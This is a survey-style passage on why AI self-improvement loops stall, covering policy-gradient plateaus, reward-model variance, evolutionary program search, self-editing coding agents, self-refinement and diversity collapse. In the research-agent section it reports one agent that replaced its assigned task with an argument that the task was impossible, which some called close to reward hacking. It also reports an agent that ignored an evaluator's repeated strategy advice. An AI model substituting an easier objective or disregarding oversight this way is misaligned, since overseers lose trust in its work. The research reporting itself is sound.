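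Tasks with many steps can be very slow to learn even when all actions start with equal probability. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain of decisions with at most three options each, where learning to act well at one point depends on having learned what to do at others. Each decision takes at least roughly as long to learn as the decision two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one decision takes 1,000 training steps, the decision two places later takes about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing take 5.6 million and 13 billion. They prove that exact policy gradient can need more than exponential time to get even moderately close to the best policy.

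Language models break the assumptions behind these favorable results. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. This can help, because training on one problem may improve performance on a related one, but it can also leave training stuck at an inferior policy. Mei and Osband give an exact example in which this happens to their own method. When a small shared network classified images of digits, however, their method still recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) shows that when a softmax policy scores actions from shared features and learns from logged data, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with only one prompt and noiseless rewards.

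Exact gradients are unavailable too, because nobody can add up the rewards of all possible outputs, and a sampled gradient is usually zero when successes are very rare. The condition about starting everywhere also fails for proofs written word by word, because a language model normally starts every attempt from the bare prompt. If it never writes the first half of a correct proof, it gets no practice at the second half.

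Small random nudges help a search leave a saddle point, but they help little in flat regions. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a long chain of states with a reward only at the end, where the gradient and many higher derivatives are exponentially small. The surface is too flat in every direction for the search to use its curvature to escape.

### Verifiers that are accurate but teach little

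Work on language models connects these plateaus to the spread of rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert\le 6L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the weights affect the logits, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's outputs. A model need not be nearly certain of its answer for this to matter. It can write a different wrong answer every time and still have no gradient, because all of those answers earn the same reward.

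To separate the effect of flatness from that of unlucky sampling, Razin, Zhou and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained each model on randomly chosen extra labels, then rewarded a label pretraining had made improbable for some of the examples. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning takes time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training takes order $\ln(1/\sigma)$, the same difference as in the two-answer example.

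The tests on real text used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts for which the model's outputs earned poor rewards that barely varied. On one of them, NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, the randomness of sampling or the bonus for random behaviour did not help. A short phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the final reward to 0.54. Using only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps for this phase kept 96% of the benefit.

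A verifier can cause the same flatness by giving nearly equal scores to good and bad answers. Researchers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they rank correctly. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can rank three answers as accurately as 0, 0.5 and 1, but they produce much smaller advantages. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training must take longer as the variance of the rewards shrinks, however accurate the reward model is.

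They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with different scorers, using a strong reward model to stand in for true quality. One scorer ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences, giving a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own output pairs correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. True quality rose more slowly with the perfect ranker than with less accurate scorers. All the scorers were on a common scale, so the difference was not simply due to units. Across the scorers, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. These correlations are rough because there were so few scorers, and the negative one is partly due to deliberately including a perfect ranker that produced slower improvement.

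Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because with an inaccurate reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall as training exploited the reward model's mistakes. How the loop uses the scores also matters. If it only picks the highest-scoring of several samples, a perfect ranking is always best and the distance between scores is irrelevant.

The spread of scores also depends on the model being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues found that different language models learned best from different reward models. A self-improvement loop changes its model every round, so a verifier that separates the first round's outputs well may give the fifth round's outputs similar scores.

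### Trying to get the first success

Drawing more samples is the most direct remedy for silent groups. With a success rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 samples to have a 50% chance of at least one success, and with a rate of one in a million it takes 693,000. This is practical when successes are merely uncommon, but impractical when the solution is so long that they are extremely rare. More samples improve the gradient estimate but don't make the gradient larger.

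Encouraging randomness helps in theory but has worked poorly in practice. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that in the tabular case, a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, makes convergence exponentially fast, although to a slightly different optimum. Qu and colleagues tried such a bonus on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The model's word choices became uncontrollably random, and it solved no more problems than with ordinary training, which made about 6% of them solvable. A random change of words is very unlikely to produce the missing idea in a proof. Allowing larger updates on rare successes had much the same result as the entropy bonus. Rewarding success in at least one of several attempts did not help either, since that objective also needs a success to start from.

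*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) therefore varies the whole approach to a problem. The method groups similar strategies from the model's earlier attempts, prompts for each group by name, and divides new attempts among the groups. It needs no reference solutions, but it is limited to strategies the model can already produce.

Partial credit can slow training. In the programming example, the program that passes all ten tests would take over in under 6,000 units of time if it alone were rewarded, about a thousand times sooner than with partial credit. But the example treats the programs as unrelated. In a real language model, a program that passes six tests may share most of its code with one that passes ten, so learning the first could make the second more likely. Partial credit should help when learning near misses makes full solutions more likely, and hurt when it doesn't.

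Curricula, which move from easy problems to hard ones, rely on the same kind of transfer, but the evidence for it conflicts. Qu and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of hard problems and easier ones that it solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when trained on them alone, but its performance levelled off lower. They attribute this to ray interference, in which policy gradients tend to keep improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and neglect those that don't. Even adding one unrelated easy problem to a single hard one slowed learning of the hard problem considerably. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case from a simulation, in which GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems and stayed at 0.0% on hard ones.

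Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, report a more encouraging result on transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of problems it solved less than 20% of the time and problems it had failed in all 32 attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 10.7% on new problems that the original model had also failed 32 times. The easier problems were much closer in difficulty to the hard ones than in Qu and colleagues' experiment, which may explain the difference. Both experiments presented the easier and harder problems together, so neither tested a true curriculum.

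Changing the format is another way to make a problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that GRPO brings little or no improvement on problems with no success in 64 attempts, and reformulates them into easier versions. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds 25% of the time, so almost every group of 32 attempts contains both correct and incorrect answers. Some of the rewarded answers are lucky guesses, though, and the model still has to apply what it learns to the original open-ended question.

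Hints have the strongest evidence among these remedies. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. They gave the model that opening as a hint to build on, and trained it on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted versions of the problems. The trained model solved 10% more of the hard problems without hints, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Its first-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics reached as much as 58%, up from the original model's 48%.

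Training with hints helps on unhinted problems partly because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase the hint, it did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones. It had practised finishing solutions but not reaching the point where the hint left off.

Direct training on the human solutions worked less well in their experiments. A long supervised phase made the model memorise the solutions, and a short one left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. This limits how far the 2023 results generalise, since a little supervised training was enough there for much simpler tasks. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to avoid the mismatch between the two styles by combining the model's own reasoning with expert solutions before reinforcement learning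 begins.

Feedback on failed attempts can also help a model improve after training has reached a plateau. Wu and Raghunathan found that running ordinary reinforcement learning for longer did not improve their model further. They then let it revise its answers after comments from a trained verifier, and rewarded it only if the final answer was correct. First-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 10.7% to 14.7%, with no verifier at test time. In a comparison across both difficulty levels, the model trained with this feedback scored 31.2% on first attempts, against 29.1% for one trained to continue from the first half of reference solutions and 23.7% before either kind of training. A version that used its own comments and no reference solutions reached 29.8%, although its rewards still depended on an answer key.

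The sign of a sparse-reward plateau is that even an oracle does not help until the model samples a correct answer. If all 32 answers are wrong, an oracle gives them all zero, as would a weaker checker that never accepts wrong answers. Rewarding the most common answer would usually give the answers different scores, but they would all still be wrong. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one attempt succeeded by chance, after which the model quickly learned to solve the problem.

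## Local optima when the loop edits text, programs or research plans

A loop that edits an answer, a prompt, an agent's code or a research plan without changing the model's weights has no gradient to follow. It also can't average 30 failed programs into a better one, whereas gradient-free search over weights can combine the scores of 30 bad copies of a model into one useful step.

In such a loop, a program is at a local optimum when none of the edits the model is likely to propose would raise its score. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, might immediately propose an edit that would, so whether a program is at a local optimum depends on the model and the prompt as much as on the program.

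### When an improvement needs two edits

Suppose a program looks up names in an unsorted list. It would run much faster if it sorted the list first and used a search method that relies on sorted data. Sorting alone only adds work, and the new search method alone makes lookups fail. Suppose also that a model proposes each edit 1% of the time, independently of the other.

A greedy loop accepts an edit only if the score rises, so it rejects either edit when it comes alone. It has to wait for a proposal that contains both, which takes 10,000 proposals on average. A loop that also keeps worse candidates can collect the edits one at a time. One of them turns up after about 50 proposals. Suppose that a share $q$ of later proposals then starts from this one-edit program, and the rest start from candidates that lead nowhere. If the model proposes each edit with probability $p$, the expected total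 is about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{2p}+\frac{1}{pq}$$

| Share of later proposals that start from the one-edit program | Expected proposals at $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 150 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 25% | 450 |
| 10% | 1,050 |
| 1% | 10,050 |

Keeping worse candidates therefore beats greedy search only if the loop returns to the right one more often than the model proposes the missing edit. The possible reduction in proposals grows quickly with the number of edits an improvement needs. With three edits, a greedy loop needs a million proposals, while a loop that uses half its later proposals on the right candidate needs about 330.

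A perfect verifier would not rescue the greedy loop, because both one-edit programs really are worse than the original.

The assumption of independent edits underestimates language models. A model that has learned why programmers sort lists will often make both changes at once, which is its main advantage over random mutation. But a model also tends to repeat certain kinds of edits, and it may propose some useful ones much less than 1% of the time.

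### Islands and grids

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built FunSearch, which they describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch keeps many programs in separate populations called islands. To make a new program, it picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. It shows both to a language model in order of score, labelled as successive versions, and asks for the next version. It then runs the new program and discards it if it fails or gives invalid output. At intervals, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

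The ordered pair gives the model some information about direction, which is part of what a gradient would provide. Two programs worked better than one, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, sets of points on a grid with three positions per dimension in which no three points lie on a line. The search started from a function that ranked all points equally and found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. The results took about a million samples. For some problems, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search several times and reported the best outcome, so a single run would be less reliable than the published results may suggest.

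AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, also evolves a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its loop, in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator runs and scores the results. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a single population tends to converge too early around the first high-scoring program. AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterpart OpenEvolve therefore keep separate populations, called islands, and copy top programs between them from time to time.

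The default settings of a related system, described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), illustrate how much islands can help. The system keeps up to 25 programs on five islands. It edits the best program on the current island with probability 0.7 and explores with probability 0.3. If it visits the islands equally often and explores by picking a program at random, a program that is mediocre overall but the best on its island receives about 15% of the edits, compared with 1.2% in a single population of the same size.

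Islands protect a program much less if it is worse than its own parent, because both are on the same island. Under the same assumptions, the one-edit program in the sorting example receives 1.2% of the edits, and the missing edit takes about 8,300 proposals. The system also shows the model five other programs as inspiration with each request, so the model may combine ideas sooner.

Many of these systems add a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into the cells of a grid by features other than their score. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better ways to rank documents, sorts them by code length and by how much they differ from the rest of the population. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring program found for it, so a short program that scores 0.5 can survive alongside a long one that scores 0.9. *RankEvolve* uses the grid to avoid the stagnation it expects if the loop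 always edits the best candidate.

*GAE* (2026) points out that under this rule the total score over all the cells can never fall. The rule also makes the search greedy within each cell. Sorting a list takes one extra line, which hardly changes a program's length or its difference from the others. The one-edit program would probably land in its parent's cell, score lower and be discarded. A grid saves a stepping stone only if it differs from its parent in a feature that the grid measures.

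*CodeEvolve* (2025) found the grid necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. It compared the grid with a population of limited size that admitted a new program whenever that program beat the worst member. Such a population also keeps more than one program, but it can fill with near-copies of the best one. Irregularly shaped cells did better than a regular grid, achieving a higher average score with fewer samples.

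*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) breaks OpenEvolve's search into its components and concludes that no design is best everywhere. The sorting example gives reason to expect this. Greedy search is faster when single edits keep improving a program, because every proposal spent on a worse candidate is wasted, but it may never find an improvement that needs several harmful edits. Developers rarely know in advance which kind of problem they have.

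In OpenEvolve, the grid supplies additional programs for the prompt, which changes what the model is likely to propose, but it does not determine which program the model edits. Chen and colleagues mention a more direct way to broaden the proposals: using several different language models to make the mutations, so that the search does not reflect the tendencies of only one.

### An archive of agents that edit themselves

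*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied archive search to a coding agent that modifies its own code. The agent's tools, prompts and procedures change, but its language model stays the same.

In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent examines logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, producing a new agent. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive whatever its score. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. A slightly worse agent with no children therefore has a reasonable chance of being selected, as the sorting example requires.

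Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents, so a greedy loop would have discarded them.

These two ancestors may not have been worse than their parents. The early stages of testing used at most 60 tasks, so scores in this range have a standard error of five or six percentage points. An archive also keeps good candidates that scored badly by chance. Picking the best agent from many noisy scores can favor one that scored well by chance. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

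Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so the better coding skills of later agents were never used for editing. This version improved early, but its gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, so a bad modification made later improvements harder. The full system outperformed both versions on both benchmarks.

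The version without an archive kept building on its latest agent even after a bad edit, whereas a greedy search would have returned to the parent. The comparison therefore shows that an archive beats building on the latest agent, but not how much it gains over keeping the best agent so far. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so adding comparisons was time-consuming.

Some of the improvement carried over to Polyglot, whose tasks the search had never used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% there, about twice the original agent's score. The model must have proposed useful features far more often than 1% of the time, because at that rate 80 iterations would have produced fewer than one useful feature on average. The agents could not modify the archive or the selection rule, so the search method did not improve.

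### Rewriting a text until it stops changing

Loops that revise text often have no selection step. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model criticizes its own draft and rewrites it in response, but nothing checks that the new version is better.

Chen and colleagues studied what such revision improves in literary translation, using nine language models and seven language pairs. The gains were mainly in fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. Revision moved the text towards the model's usual way of writing, whatever was wrong with the draft.

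If $f(y)$ is the model's revision of a text $y$, the loop settles once it reaches a fixed point, where $f(y)=y$ or nearly so. This text need not be a local optimum of quality, because the loop never measured quality.

DeVilling (2025) calls this pattern the Mirror Loop in *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Each model was asked to review and improve its previous answer for ten rounds. The models changed less text as the rounds went on. The edit distance between rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the late ones. The drop was about 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. On tasks with a known answer, accuracy did not rise, and errors often remained even as the prose became neater.

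At the third round of other runs, DeVilling inserted one outside check, such as a calculation, a factual lookup or the result of running code. The amount of change rebounded by 28%, and the text kept changing in later rounds without further checks.

The main result is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that grounding fixes the problem. A good editor should also change less as a text approaches its best form, so the flat accuracy is more informative than the 55% drop in edit distance. The rebound is harder to interpret because any new material in the prompt might cause a larger rewrite, and the experiment needed a comparison with irrelevant insertions. The reported benefit is also more change rather than more correct answers. The 144 sequences averaged 12 per combination of model and task type, split between the two conditions. The models were small and are now old, and all runs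 used the same sampling temperature.

In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), Li, Wu and Boulet argue that repeated correction can trap a model in its first faulty line of reasoning. Their method instead discards an answer judged wrong and has the model write a new one without seeing the old one. When an oracle identified the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 averaged 76.9% accuracy on nine tests with this method, compared with 70.7% with Reflexion, which revised up to three times. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 75.9% and 73.3%. But unlike Reflexion, the new method also let the model consult a collection of past mistakes that a stronger model had corrected, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from starting again.

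### Research agents that do not turn back

A research agent uses its own judgement, rather than an explicit rule, to choose what to try next and which candidates to keep. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing hardware. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

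The agents handled the engineering, but the reviewers gave their papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the human researchers' early approaches. They tested the most ambitious ones first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining time on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could work.

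Abandoning each idea after one weak test resembles greedy search with a noisy verifier. Suppose an idea is right and a small experiment detects this 30% of the time. An agent that tests the idea once and never returns to it has a 70% chance of losing it. Two more independent tests would reduce that chance to 34%, and one larger experiment might reduce it more.

In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They used helper agents for other work, but rarely to start over without any memory of the failed approaches. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

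Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, leaving little to develop the one it chose, so agents that fail in this way do not always leave money unspent.

The evidence comes from two research questions and five runs, including two early trials without extended reasoning. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged a negative result. The team disagreed about the cause.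 Their explanations ranged from a lack of creativity to "epistemic lock-in", in which early conclusions become too hard to revise.

A larger study finds the same reluctance to change course on a task with a clear score. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 attempts by AI agents to train a small language model for a particular benchmark within ten hours. They define a strategy as a training method, a source of data and a sequence of training stages. Anything else an agent adjusts, such as the learning rate, counts as execution. If $V^*$ is the best possible score, $V^*(s_1)$ the best possible with the agent's initial strategy and $V$ the score it achieved, then

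$$V^*-V=\underbrace{\big(V^*-V^*(s_1)\big)}_{\text{strategy}}+\underbrace{\big(V^*(s_1)-V\big)}_{\text{execution}}$$

An agent that never changes strategy can reduce only the second part.

Agents rarely changed strategy between successive training runs, doing so in 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). Their initial choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all the model's weights on example answers, while Codex CLI usually trained a small set of added weights. These patterns held across all seven benchmarks and four base models.

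The 2.1% is probably an underestimate. Lim and colleagues could compare the data sources of only 1,401 pairs, and the source changed in 38 of those (2.7%). Changes of training method are easier to detect, and there were 35 among all the pairs (about 1%). Together the two rates are still under 4%. An agent should keep a good strategy, so a low rate can be reasonable. But agents also kept their strategies on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems on which most scores stayed close to zero.

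Lim and colleagues then gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a research journal, a library of training advice and a second agent, the evaluator, that analysed each result. The agent's average score across three benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 48.6%. In the three runs they examined closely, one per benchmark, the agent followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. Those 21 include repeats, because a suggestion was counted each time it recurred. On the programming benchmark, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and trained on example answers 14 times instead.

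Finally, they resumed three completed runs from the middle, each in two ways. In one continuation they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, and in the other they told it to switch to a particular strategy based on reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Agent's original continuation | Asked to reconsider | Told what to switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
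| Programming (HumanEval) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Every time the agent was asked to reconsider, it kept training on example answers. Telling it to switch worked much better on the first two benchmarks, but the differences on the third are too small to mean anything. The earlier training may have been necessary, since it taught the model to produce answers in a form that a program could check, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward.

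The researchers chose the branching points and new strategies after seeing how the original runs had gone, and used one run per benchmark. The results therefore show that a better route existed, but not that agents should generally switch more often. When agents in the larger collection switched training methods themselves, the outcomes were mixed. One switch raised a score from 8% to 16.7%, and another lowered an outside measure of quality from 0.539 to 0.478.

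In a separate test on AIME, a human reviewer persuaded the agent to choose reinforcement learning before training began. The agent reached its best score early, then spent the remaining time adjusting details of that strategy without improving, so its tendency to stick with one strategy was not specific to one training method.

The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues abandoned ideas too quickly, while those studied by Lim and colleagues kept a strategy for too long, but both rarely returned to an earlier decision with new evidence. An archive could store the options they passed over, but the low rate of strategy changes suggests that something outside the agent's own judgement would have to determine when it revisits them. Lim and colleagues propose making agents choose explicitly between continuing and switching after every evaluation, and training them on paired runs that show the result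 of each choice.

### A better answer to a question no longer worth asking

A loop can escape every local optimum and still do useless work if its evaluator is out of date. Suppose a delivery company evolves a program for packing boxes into its vans. The score is exact, the candidates are varied and the program improves every month. If the company replaces the vans with larger ones and nobody updates the evaluator, the program will keep getting better at packing the old vans.

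Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in, one of four failure modes they name. It differs from the lock-in that Lim and colleagues observed, where the benchmark score showed that the strategy was failing. Chen and colleagues argue that a loop cannot detect frame lock-in from its own measurements, because only someone outside the loop can notice that the objective has lost its purpose.

The evidence for frame lock-in is thin and mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues cite agents that rediscovered correct answers in physics simulations while defending an explanation that their own data contradicted. They also cite work in which giving agents records of earlier failed attempts sped up progress on open-ended tasks but sometimes kept a capable agent within the earlier run's approach. Both cases show agents thinking too narrowly, but neither involves a loop whose objective became obsolete.

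Asking a model to judge research directions would solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals in which twelve leading models overrated the proposals' soundness. Better judges might correct that bias, but they would still evaluate only the proposals they were given. Someone has to think of alternatives and notice when the current question no longer matters.

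A loop could also revise its own objective. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, so that progress is not defined by one fixed benchmark, but the loop could then drift towards objectives that are easier to meet. The detector agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made this kind of change when it stopped trying to build a detector and argued that none could exist. Some of their collaborators considered this close to reward hacking, although the agent reported its experiments honestly.

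## How repeated rounds narrow what a model produces

An archive lets a loop return to a program it once passed over. A loop that trains a model's weights usually has no archive, so an alternative answer is available only while the model still produces it. Filtering needs different answers to choose from, but training on the filtered answers tends to leave fewer alternatives for the next round. Researchers call this diversity collapse.

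Repeated rounds narrow what a model produces for two separate reasons. Rewards shift probability towards successes that are already common, and would do so even with unlimited samples. The model also loses rare answers by chance when it trains on a limited sample, with or without rewards.

### How rewards drain rare successes

Suppose a model knows two correct methods for a problem. It uses the common one 60% of the time and the rare one 5% of the time, and gets the problem wrong in the remaining 35%. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so both have an advantage of 0.35. As in the earlier example of the mediocre and excellent programs, the more probable option's logit rises faster. Here it rises 12 times as fast, so the rare method becomes less likely even though it is never wrong. If training follows the exact gradient until accuracy reaches 99%, the rare method's probability falls from 5%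 to 1.2%.

That does no harm on this problem, but it can on a similar problem that only the rare method solves. If the model uses each method with the same probability on that problem as on this one, training lowers the chance that 64 attempts include a correct answer from 96% to 54%.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. For options with probabilities $p_i$,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

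Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. In the example, it falls from 0.82 to 0.12. $e^H$ is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Here it falls from 2.3 to 1.1. For language models, researchers usually calculate the entropy of each token choice and average over the text.

When an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z$, entropy changes by approximately

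$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ln p,\ \Delta z\big)$$

where the covariance weights each option by its probability. Entropy falls when the options that were already likely gain most, and rises when a rare option earns an unexpectedly high reward. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. They also fitted a simple relation between entropy and test performance $R$:

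$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model. Read this way, the model gives up its effective options at a fixed rate of exchange for performance. When only one option is left, $e^H=1$ and performance has reached its ceiling of $b-a$.

The runs covered eleven models and three training algorithms, according to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025). In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

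A fit this good does not show that loss of entropy causes the plateau, because both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, as many do during training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to work in which deliberately minimising entropy improved performance, and questions whether the link is causal. Entropy also falls partly because common training algorithms clip each update, which limits how far it can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy even when the rewards are random and so carry no information about which answers are right. Adjusting the limits prevented the collapse in its experiments on mathematics.

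Cui and colleagues tried to slow the loss of entropy. One of their methods, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a training library, compares it with ordinary GRPO on seven mathematics tests. KL-Cov raised the average score from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion one. Once the GRPO run had levelled off, entropy in the KL-Cov run was more than ten times as high. The ceiling $b-a$ therefore applies to runs without such measures and is not a fixed property of the model. Little of the largest gain was specific to KL-Cov, though. On one competition test it raised the larger model's score from 21.8 to 36.8, but raising the upper clipping limit alone achieved 35.6.

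Narrowing may also make a model worse at judging its own answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

### The dispute over pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is the share of problems for which a filter examining 256 answers would have a correct one to select. A problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt contributes $1-(1-p)^k$ to the average over problems.

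Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but as $k$ grew, the original (base) models caught up and usually overtook them on mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at $k=128$.

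The decline grew with training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones (all figures in per cent):

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
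| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

When pass@1 holds or rises while pass@k at large $k$ falls, it is a sign that the loop is using up its variety. Song and colleagues saw a similar fall in their self-grading loops. Here, most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, before most of the narrowing, but someone who watched only pass@1 would see steady progress.

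Narrowing does not have to occur at every stage. In the same study, a model trained with the Reinforce++ algorithm scored slightly higher than the base model at $k=256$ on all three problem sets, and its pass@1 on new competition problems was nearly triple the base model's. The differences at $k=256$ were under one percentage point, so they show little more than that accuracy can rise a lot without much loss of coverage.

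Low entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its word choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better at large $k$ but still trailed the base model. Raising the temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives at each word, whether or not they belong to a useful method that training had suppressed. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. A method the model uses 5% of the time is missing from 66% of groups of 8 but only 19% of groups of 32, so larger groups give rare successes more chances to earn a reward.

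Counting solved problems at large $k$ can give a model credit for lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 samples on the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That many random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To address this, they removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the curves looked much the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six. These numbers are small, but the programming results support them, since lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

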